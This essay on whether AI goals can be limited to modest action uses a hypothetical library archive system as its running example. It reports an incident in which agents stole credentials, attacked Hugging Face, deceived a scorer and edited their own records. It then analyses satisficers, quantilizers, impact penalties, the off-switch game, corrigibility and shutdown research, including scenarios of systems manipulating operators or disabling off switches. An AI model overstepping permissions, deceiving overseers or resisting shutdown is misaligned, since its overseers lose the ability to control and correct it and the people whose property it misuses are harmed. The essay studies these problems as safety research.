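Persistence made the habits more dangerous. In OpenAI's data, agents became more likely to join the message board the harder their task was and the longer they were allowed to reason. A model that never gives up on an impossible task will eventually have tried everything it is permitted to do, leaving only forbidden actions to try.

This complicates the finding by Hägele and colleagues that longer reasoning makes a model's errors more scattered. On the message board, longer reasoning led hundreds of agents to the same wrong plan. But there was still plenty of confusion as they carried it out. Agents set off one another's alarms, overwrote shared files, and confidently predicted events that didn't happen. Their reasons for deceiving the scorer rested on a mistake that none of them discovered. The incident looked partly like an industrial accident and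 partly like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### How good is the evidence?

Everything METR reports about the agents' motives comes from what they wrote while reasoning. Words such as "believed" and "wanted" are shorthand for this written reasoning, and a written reason may not be the real cause of an action. In this case, the actions support the written reasons fairly well, because agents that wrote about the scorer also built tools to study it, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

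The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR worries that this made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their coordination more impressive. Some agents had practised altering the records of their own actions, and traces of this appear in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out others that were harder to detect.

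OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* calls these terms extremely restrictive and argues that the law should require outside investigations of serious incidents. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The limits on scope matter more here, because METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source on how the behaviour arose.

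The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and had left them a way to communicate. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary product set-up, which includes a system prompt telling the model to stay within bounds, could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. But the reduction may offer less protection than it seems to when agents share what they find. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and in this incident a single agent found the credentials that started the attack.

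Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack alongside the research model, and METR mentions reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. A quirk of a single model is therefore a less likely cause, but these incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last one we get. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is a prediction about later systems. The incident gives it only limited support, because the agents reasoned constantly about getting past automatic checks, but METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people.

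### How close is this to the archive system?

The resemblance is closest in the middle of the story, where agents working on a task with a modest aim met an obstacle and used other people's property to get around it. They collected credentials, computing power and internet access because these might be useful later, as the convergence thesis predicts. When one approach was blocked, they looked for another, as the library would expect its system to do if it were steadily pursuing preservation.

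The agents were also ready to drop a means that had stopped being useful. The most important early coordinator on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was supposed to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the break-in, although its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Its apparent loss of interest is some evidence that the agents didn't want access for its own sake.

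The incident is only a modest test of the convergence thesis, though, because the thesis is about agents with very different terminal goals. These agents had different puzzles, but nearly all of them were trying to get a pass from the same scorer and came from the same two models, so it isn't surprising that they settled on the same means.

The agents in this incident showed no sign of a goal that lasted beyond the task. They planned until their budgets ran out, whereas the archive system plans over a century. The attack faded after a large group of them stopped running at the same moment on July 12, and METR doesn't know why they stopped. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked and reported it to the board, and one decided to wait for the service to recover. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents cared about test scores in general, or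 would have tried to improve the score of a model taking the same test a year later.

Their work did outlast them in another way, because later agents built on it. The first agent on the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain control of the package server. An archive system might similarly carry on a plan for years without having a lasting goal of its own, if each new copy read the last one's notes and treated them as instructions.

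## Can a goal be limited so that it calls only for modest action?

The simplest way to make the archive system less ambitious is to give it a smaller goal. The library could ask it to store one copy of each work on a list of 10,000, instead of telling it to maximise the number of works with an intact copy.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that limiting a goal in this way could fail. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. In Salib and Goldstein's retelling, the AI makes them, begins checking its count, and eventually turns the solar system into counting equipment. The AI might have miscounted, or have false memories of making paperclips, so a maximiser with no other goal always gains a little by checking again. A smaller target doesn't help, as the earlier case of the 32 paperclips shows.

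Suppose the archive system's utility is 1 if every work on the list has an intact copy and 0 if not. After copying everything, the system is 99.9% sure of success, and each audit finds and repairs nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes. The first audit adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the system never has a reason to stop.

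The system would stop auditing if further audits did its goal more harm than good. If each audit had a one-in-a-million chance of permanently destroying a work, the fourth would reduce doubt by 0.9 in a million but add a risk of one in a million, so the system would stop after the third. People stop sooner because they have other uses for their time. Neither limit is reliable for a very capable system, which could build gentler scanners, or enough machines to audit the collection and do everything else too.

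The list also has to stay fixed. If the library asked for a copy of each *known* work, every newly discovered manuscript would leave the system one copy short, and the system would have a reason to discourage people from looking for more.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

If the system gets no credit beyond 10,000 works, its utility function is capped. It no longer has a reason to fill warehouses with worthless poems, but it still picks whichever plan has the highest expected utility. A satisficer instead accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

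| Plan | Chance that the list is complete |
|---|---|
| Copy everything and check once | 98.5% |
| Copy everything and check three times | 99.2% |
| Take control of the data centres and their power supply, then copy | 99.9% |

A maximiser with a capped utility function takes control of the data centres. A satisficer with a threshold of 98% could choose any of the three plans, because its definition doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks. If it considers simple plans first and stops at the first acceptable one, it will copy everything and check once. That restraint comes from its search order, so a different search could lead it to take control of the data centres too.

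The threshold can also rule out the modest plans. At 99.5%, only the takeover passes. The same happens at 98% if there is a 5% chance that the operators will cancel the project and the takeover would stop them. The two modest plans then fall to 93.6% and 94.2%, below the threshold.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, mentions another objection. A satisficer, which aims only to meet a threshold, might build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is an extremely effective way to meet that threshold.

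### Quantilizers

The announcement was for a paper by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, who proposed a rule that does settle which acceptable plan to choose. A quantilizer, as she called it in the paper (2016), works in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some trusted way of choosing. For the archive system, this could be how often experienced librarians would choose each plan.
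2. Rank the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked plans until they make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With *q* at 0.1, the system picks at random from the top tenth of what librarians would do. Discarding nine-tenths of the distribution makes each surviving plan about ten times as likely as before. In general, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves, the quantilizer's probability of choosing a plan, Q(a), is limited by the plan's base probability, D(a):

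$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the library doesn't know which plans are harmful.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the librarian's plans is disastrous, and a disaster does 1,000 points of harm that the utility function doesn't count. Suppose the plans' scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 100.

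| *q* | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster | Average score minus the highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the librarians) | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 89.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 10 | −0.05 |

Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.001 adds less than 5 points to the average score but makes a disaster up to a hundred times as likely. The best guarantee in this example is about 95.5, at a *q* of about 0.045. The chances of disaster in the table are upper limits, which the quantilizer reaches only if every disastrous plan scores high enough to be kept. This is plausible for the archive system, whose drastic plans scored well because they were drastic.

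The guarantee fails if the overlooked effects can be enormously good as well as bad. For example, the base distribution might contain one plan that does great unlisted harm and another that does equally great unlisted good. The librarians would then do no harm on average, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful plan and discard the good one. Carey shows that if there is no limit on how good or how bad these effects can be, only straightforward imitation of people keeps a guarantee.

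Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise those points leaned forward and fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring human attempts, did better than the maximising agents in all three games. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that the safest version may often be no more useful than copying people.

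### Where the base distribution comes from

A language model could supply the plans, since it can write thousands of them. Best-of-*n* sampling, which Gao and colleagues tested, already has a similar bound. An answer can be selected only if the model writes it, so its chance of being selected is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in a single draw.

But the bound gives no protection if the model often proposes harmful plans. Over 90% of the experienced agents on OpenAI's improvised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a quantilizer had drawn its plans from the same model in the same situation, the bound would have allowed it to attack every time, even with a *q* of 0.9.

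MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its job to a maximiser if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That assumption was more plausible in 2015 than it is now, because many people give work to AI agents every day and a distribution based on current habits would include plenty of delegation.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If each job a quantilizer does has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand jobs is about 63%, compared with about 10% if the librarians did the jobs themselves. The problem is worse when a disaster takes several small steps. Suppose a takeover needs four steps, and a librarian would take each one independently one time in ten. Librarians would then take all four once in 10,000 attempts, while a quantilizer that applied a *q* of 0.1 separately to each step could take all four every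 time.

The library could apply *q* once, to a plan for the whole year, but it would then need to know how likely librarians were to choose each possible year-long plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, and its algorithm for finding the best policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. It assumes a form of independence between costs, which seems doubtful when steps that are harmless alone cause harm together.

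A quantilizer still ranks plans by a utility function. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project that tries to avoid using one, because its members doubt that any objective function is adequate to make a very capable AI behave morally.

### Penalties for changing the world

Unlike a quantilizer, which limits how unusual a plan can be, an impact penalty discourages plans that change the world too much. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that show why a penalty is better than a ban. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which a ban on irreversible acts would forbid. With a penalty of the right size, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by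 walking into the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

The agent's score is its reward minus a weight times the distance between the current state of the world, *s*, and some baseline state, *b*. One measure of this distance is relative reachability:

$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of possible states, and R(s;y) is how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *y*. R is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, 0 if it can never get there, and smaller the more steps it needs. If an action puts 4 out of 10 states out of reach, and each had a reachability of 0.9 from the baseline, the penalty is 0.36. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine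 more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions and subtracts a penalty from the main reward:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i(s,a) is the most the agent could get from auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the archive system could get 10 from each of three auxiliary rewards if it did nothing now, and taking over a data centre would raise each to 16. The total change would be 18, which is divided by the 30 available after doing nothing and multiplied by λ to give a penalty of 0.6λ.

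The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. This fits the convergence thesis. If power is useful for most goals, then an agent that gains power will be better able to achieve most randomly chosen goals, and the penalty will increase.

This penalty counts gains as well as losses, which matters because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder changes people want.

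### Compared with what?

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline, and the obvious choices encourage strange behaviour.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Behaviour this can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | how it was when the agent began | taking a dish off a sushi belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | how it would be if the agent had never acted | saving a vase for a reward, then putting it back where it will break |
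| Stepwise inaction | how it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | causing damage that inaction would have caused anyway |

Eating is irreversible, so the first agent avoids a penalty by preventing the meal. The second is penalized for as long as the vase survives, because the vase would have broken without its help. Under the third baseline, the agent is penalized only once for each change, at the moment it makes the change. This usually works better, but in an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the car would crash if the agent did nothing.

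The sushi and vase examples came from experiments in grid worlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues ran five tests of whether an agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, undo its own rescue of a vase, or stop an object on its way to someone. An agent with no penalty failed the first three. The full version of attainable utility preservation, with a stepwise baseline, passed all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests.

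The successful agent had a perfect model of its small world. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test, because it compared only the next step and the shutdown came later. When the penalty's strength, λ, was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. The 2018 and 2019 experiments clearly showed how a penalty can go wrong, but not that one would work in a library.

### Freezing a culture

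Choosing a baseline is unusually difficult when the goal is preservation, because the system's job is to prevent certain changes. Suppose a village has 100 songs, and its singers, if left alone, would alter 19 of them and forget one over the next ten years.

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, it also counts changes that come from the village's ordinary life. The penalty would be lowest if the system kept all 100 songs exactly as they were, so a penalty meant to restrain the system would give it another reason to stop people changing their songs.

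Under the inaction baseline, the system isn't penalized for the 19 altered songs, but the forgotten song also counts as the normal result. If the system recorded that song, it would be penalized for the deviation as long as the recording survived. After collecting its reward for saving the song, it could end the penalty by deleting the recording, much as the agent put the vase back on the belt.

With stepwise inaction, the system incurs a penalty once for making the recording and has no reason to delete it. But this baseline includes the effects of whatever the system has already done. If it paid the villagers for years to sing only the old versions, and they lost the habit of inventing new ones, the songs would stay the same even if the system did nothing today, so today's penalty would be zero.

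It is probably best to reward the system for recordings and apply an inaction baseline only to what people sing. The system would then need to predict how the songs would have changed if nobody had ever switched it on. Krakovna and colleagues could use a simulator for this in their grid worlds, but nobody has one for a village. Recording can also change the songs, since singers may start to treat the recorded version as the correct one.

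*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects generally uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. A large penalty would mean that the system had changed the village a great deal, but the villagers might be very happy with the changes.

### From grid worlds to software agents

Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory* (2025) combines it with a penalty for negative effects only. This lets an agent make improvements without penalty, but it may remove the protection for the off switch that Turner and colleagues achieved by also penalising gains.

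Computing exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside a grid world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore replaces the auxiliary rewards with the judgements of weaker AI systems. Each overseer scores every action the main agent is considering, as well as a cautious default action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the default's. The agent picks the action with the highest utility after subtracting λ times the penalty.

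The method also sets λ automatically. After each step it applies the rule

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha)$$

where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operators will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.1, one full violation raises λ by 0.09, and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. It therefore takes nine clean steps to undo the effect of one violation.

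Overman and Bayati tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing text adventures in which players can profit from lying, stealing or hurting people. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. In one game, ten runs at each setting gave these averages:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
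| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths, apparently without reducing the reward, while the strictest also cut the reward by more than a quarter. Rewards varied widely between runs, so differences of a few points mean little. In a separate coding test, where the researchers secretly told the agent to sabotage some of its work, stricter targets reduced the sabotage but also left more problems unsolved.

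This is real progress on choosing λ, but it doesn't make the archive system's worst plans safe. The rule limits the long-run rate of harm, so one catastrophe in a thousand steps would easily meet a 5% target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method also needs a default action that does no harm, and doing nothing would be harmful for a system that keeps a vault cool.

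### How often do agents overstep?

Side effects are common enough in agents' ordinary work that penalising them may be worth the drawbacks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks in which an agent could change shared records. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the models made changes that the user hadn't authorised. They also did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only the final result would have missed many of these changes.

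*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), by contrast, found that agents rarely wrote anything they hadn't been asked to write. The two results are compatible. The first benchmark includes deliberate traps, so its 15.2% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The second paper covered short tasks on a single platform and examined the agents' requests, but not all the changes those requests caused. Its authors expect side effects to matter more in harder settings.

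To count unauthorised changes, the first benchmark had to specify which record the agent could edit in each task, which fields it could change, and whether it could notify anyone. A library that wrote such a specification to measure unauthorised changes could also use it to restrict the system.

### Deadlines, budgets and permissions

Adding a deadline to a goal stops an agent from endlessly checking that it has succeeded. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and so has no time to gather resources. Even that agent might spend years afterwards confirming that the milk had arrived. If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can affect whether it succeeded.

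However, a goal with a deadline also gives the agent no reason to care what happens afterward. An archive system that has until Friday to finish its list might overload the library's servers on Thursday night and leave them broken on Saturday. It would also do nothing about risks that develop over decades, though protecting against those is much of why the library wants an archive. Renewing the goal each year helps only if the system doesn't plan for the renewals, since otherwise it has a long-term goal again.

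A budget limits how much storage, money and computing the system can use. The drawback for the library is that a system with money for only two copies of each work can't make a third. A budget also limits only the resources it covers, and the system may be able to use other people's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and computers, and an archive system could persuade a charity to pay for a warehouse.

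Restricting the system to a list of permitted actions is more direct and, as Skalse and colleagues' results suggest, can make an imperfect goal safer. But a short list may permit more than it seems to. On some tasks in *Terminal Agents Suffice*, the most common change an agent made was to create a script that could run any code its login allowed. A list that permitted the agent to "create a record" would have permitted this too.

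It also matters whether a limit is only an instruction or something outside the system enforces it. OpenAI told its agents to get the flag only by exploiting the given weakness, but hundreds of them tried other routes. If their computers had not been able to reach the internet, agents with the same intentions would have done much less damage.

### One task under each limit

Suppose the archive system has stored 9,990 of the 10,000 works. The last ten are on a university's server, and the university hasn't replied to the system's requests. The system could copy them by breaking into the server.

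| Limit | Would the system break in? | What the library gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Capped utility | Yes, if that is the likeliest way to complete the list | Works that aren't on the list |
| Satisficer that accepts 99% of the list | It doesn't need to, since it already has 99.9% | Perhaps the last ten works |
| Quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 | At most ten times as often as librarians would | Good plans that no librarian would think of |
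| Impact penalty with a stepwise baseline | Quite possibly, because copying a file changes very little | Large changes it would welcome, such as a new vault |
| Deadline | Quite possibly, and in more of a hurry | Care for the works after the deadline |
| Budget | Quite possibly, because a break-in is cheap | Extra copies and repairs |
| Enforced list of permitted actions | No, unless a permitted action gives it a way in | Time spent waiting for permission |

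An impact penalty is poorly suited to preventing a break-in because it measures how much the world changes, and a break-in is wrong mainly because nobody permitted it. The penalty would work better against a takeover of the country's data centres, which would greatly change what the system could do. Permissions wouldn't necessarily protect the village's singers. A system that is allowed to write letters could praise the old versions of the songs year after year until nobody dared to change them, without ever exceeding its budget or taking a forbidden action.

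For the ten missing works, the library's best choice is probably to restrict the system to a list of permitted actions and have it stop and ask when it gets stuck. A librarian could then call the university.

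## Should an AI system have fixed terminal goals of its own?

When the archive system can't get the ten missing works, it asks for help only because its list of permitted actions leaves it no other option. If it found a loophole in the list, it would have no reason to keep asking. Some researchers would therefore change the system's goal. It would try to do what people want without being sure what that is, so it would treat their answers and objections as evidence of their wishes.

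The usual model of an AI system that pursues a person's goals rather than its own is an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine share one utility function, the person's, but the machine starts out uncertain about it and has to learn it from what the person says and does. The machine still has a fixed goal in one sense, which is to satisfy the person, but which actions serve that goal depends on what it learns about the person's preferences.

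### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the archive system plans to move every old manuscript in the country into one vault. It thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −30 to people. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, and switching itself off is worth 0. A well-informed librarian would approve the plan if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so asking her is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The system asks, and it has no reason to disable the off switch, because the librarian can use the switch to prevent the −30 outcome.

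Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally by her own utility, asking is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The proof depends on her choice giving the robot information about whether the action is good. If the robot expected to be stopped at random half the time, asking would be worth −5, and switching itself off would be better.

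Real librarians make mistakes. If this one approved the bad plan 40% of the time, asking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−30) = −1, so the system should switch itself off without asking. It should ask only if she would approve the bad plan less than a third of the time.

A different mistake matters more when the system is confident. Suppose the librarian stops every bad plan but also blocks 5% of good ones.

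| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect judge | Ask this librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 8.55 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.41 |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 9.49 |

As the system becomes surer of the plan, the benefit of asking a perfect judge shrinks towards zero. With this librarian, the benefit turns negative once the system is more than about 98.4% sure, so it prefers to act without asking her.

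People sometimes want a system to ignore attempts to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give her an off switch. But a system that is wrongly confident it knows better will ignore the librarian's attempt to switch it off, just as the car would ignore the toddler's. Designers can't fix this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because a system that doubts everything can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the loss from this extra doubt grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

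The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the archive system could learn whether the plan was good by reading the library's private letters. Carrying out the plan only if it was good would be worth 5, while asking the librarian who approves 40% of bad plans is worth −1. The system would therefore have a reason to disable its switch, read the letters and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it to later work.

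A year earlier, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had raised the more basic objection that uncertainty helps only with the questions designers leave open. The paper's example is a system that has to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Likewise, an archive system that was certain people wanted intact copies, and unsure only about the file format, would consult librarians about formats but ignore their requests to stop.

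### A benign goal that is no longer in doubt

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considered a system that has a good goal and no doubts left. People may still switch it off out of caution, fear or political pressure, and it loses some progress each time they do. The system therefore has a reason to make people less likely to switch it off, even if its goal is exactly what they asked for.

Clark adds that being sure of its goal isn't enough to give a system this reason to resist oversight. The system must also expect its overseers to catch none of its errors. Suppose the archive system expects to save 1,000 works this year, and there is a 2% chance that the operators will stop it and prevent it from saving 500 of them. Oversight then loses 10 works on average. But if there is also a 5% chance that the system will make a mistake that would destroy 600 works, and the operators would catch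 it, oversight saves 30 works on average and is worth keeping. This gives an AI system a second reason to accept correction, which doesn't depend on doubt about what people want. This reason also weakens as the system becomes more capable. If the chance of the mistake falls to 1%, oversight saves only 6 works on average and still loses 10.

Even a goal of human welfare doesn't remove the problem. A system with that goal can't achieve it by getting rid of people, but it could flatter or mislead the few who control the switch so that they never use it. Suppose 20 operators oversee a system that serves 10 million people, and the system adds up everyone's welfare equally. Reducing the operators' welfare to nothing would lower the total by two millionths, so manipulating them would still raise the total if it improved other people's welfare by more than that. Clark grants that the argument fails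 if the goal forbids the system from violating people's autonomy, or if everyone is worse off when oversight becomes a formality. He also grants that nobody knows how many real systems are this confident.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues wanted systems that would accept correction whatever their goals were. They call a system corrigible if it does at least four things. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. And it preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

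Simple maximisation conflicts with all four. An archive system that maximises the number of works it holds would resist being changed to help readers instead, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't choose to make staples.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an AI system for deception leaves its incentive to deceive in place, so the system would look for ways to mislead people that didn't meet the programmers' definition of deception. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build a system that has no incentive to deceive anyone.

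"Corrigibility" simplifies the problem to a single shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses it, do nothing to prevent or cause a press, build only other systems that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The simplest design gives the system one score for its work if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the archive system expects 100 points for its work, and the operators have a 20% chance of pressing the button. With effort that lowers its score by 5 points, the system can either persuade them never to press the button or provoke them until they are 90% likely to press it.

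| Score for shutting down | Leave the operators alone | Persuade them not to press | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 300 | 140 | 95 | 279.5 |

If the score for shutting down is too low, the system manipulates people into leaving it on. If the score is too high, the system manipulates them into switching it off, for example by causing alarming damage. A score of 100 works here, but it can stop working when the system's expectations change. If the system finds a forgotten collection and now expects 150 points, leaving the operators alone is worth 140 points, while persuading them to leave it on is worth 145.

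A technique called utility indifference keeps the two scores level. When someone presses the button, the system gets its shutdown score plus a correction:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\,a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\,a]$$

U_N is the score for normal work, U_S is the score for shutting down, and *a* is what the system did beforehand. Whatever the system does, it now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. It therefore won't give up any of its work score to make a press more or less likely, and it still shuts down if someone presses the button.

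Soares and colleagues found two faults in this version. The system behaves as though nobody will press the button, so it puts no effort into making shutdown work. If it wrote the software for a fleet of vault robots, it would make no effort to ensure they obeyed a stop command, however much damage they might do after the system itself had shut down.

The correction can also give the system a reason to press its own button. Suppose the system will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the correction would treat the system as if it were certain to get 10, and the system would build the arm. A system that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive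 after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues conclude that the problem was wide open in 2015, and that solving it might require abandoning utility maximisation. They also had no satisfactory definition of shutting down. For example, a system halfway through a construction project could endanger people nearby if it stopped its machines at once, but dismantling the site safely might keep parts of the system running for days.

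Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks arguments of this kind overlook that a request can change what a system prefers. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting on a walk, but if he asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, so a system that cares about people should want to comply. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only for a system that wants what people want and thinks they may know better. Corrigibility is supposed to cover systems that training has left with some other goal.

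### Not minding when shutdown comes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued that a sensible agent's preferences can be incomplete, uses this incompleteness to design an agent that accepts shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he proposes training agents to have no preference between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An archive system that met it would prefer saving 60 works before a noon shutdown to saving 50 before a noon shutdown, but would have no preference between saving 60 before a noon shutdown and saving 500 before an evening one.

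Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, POST leads to a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores how its choices affect the chances of different shutdown times. Suppose the operators are 50% likely to stop the archive system at noon, and the system could make sure it runs until evening by spending some effort on disabling the button.

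| Plan | Works saved by noon | Works saved by evening |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50 | 100 |
| Disable the button | 45 | 95 |

An ordinary maximiser expects to save 75 works if it leaves the button alone and 95 if it disables the button, so it chooses to disable it. An agent with Neutrality+ compares the plans as if each shutdown time had the same probability under both. At every shutdown time, disabling the button saves five fewer works than leaving it alone, so this agent leaves it alone.

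Developers train this behavior with a reward function that gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins efficiently and varied the length of their runs. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

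They then put the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after training | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama, before and after training | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

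The change carried over to a situation the models hadn't trained on, which is encouraging. But a library couldn't rely on a system that gives something up 30% of the time to influence its shutdown. And since the models were choosing between options set out in a prompt, the results don't show what a model would do in the middle of a long job it was trained to finish.

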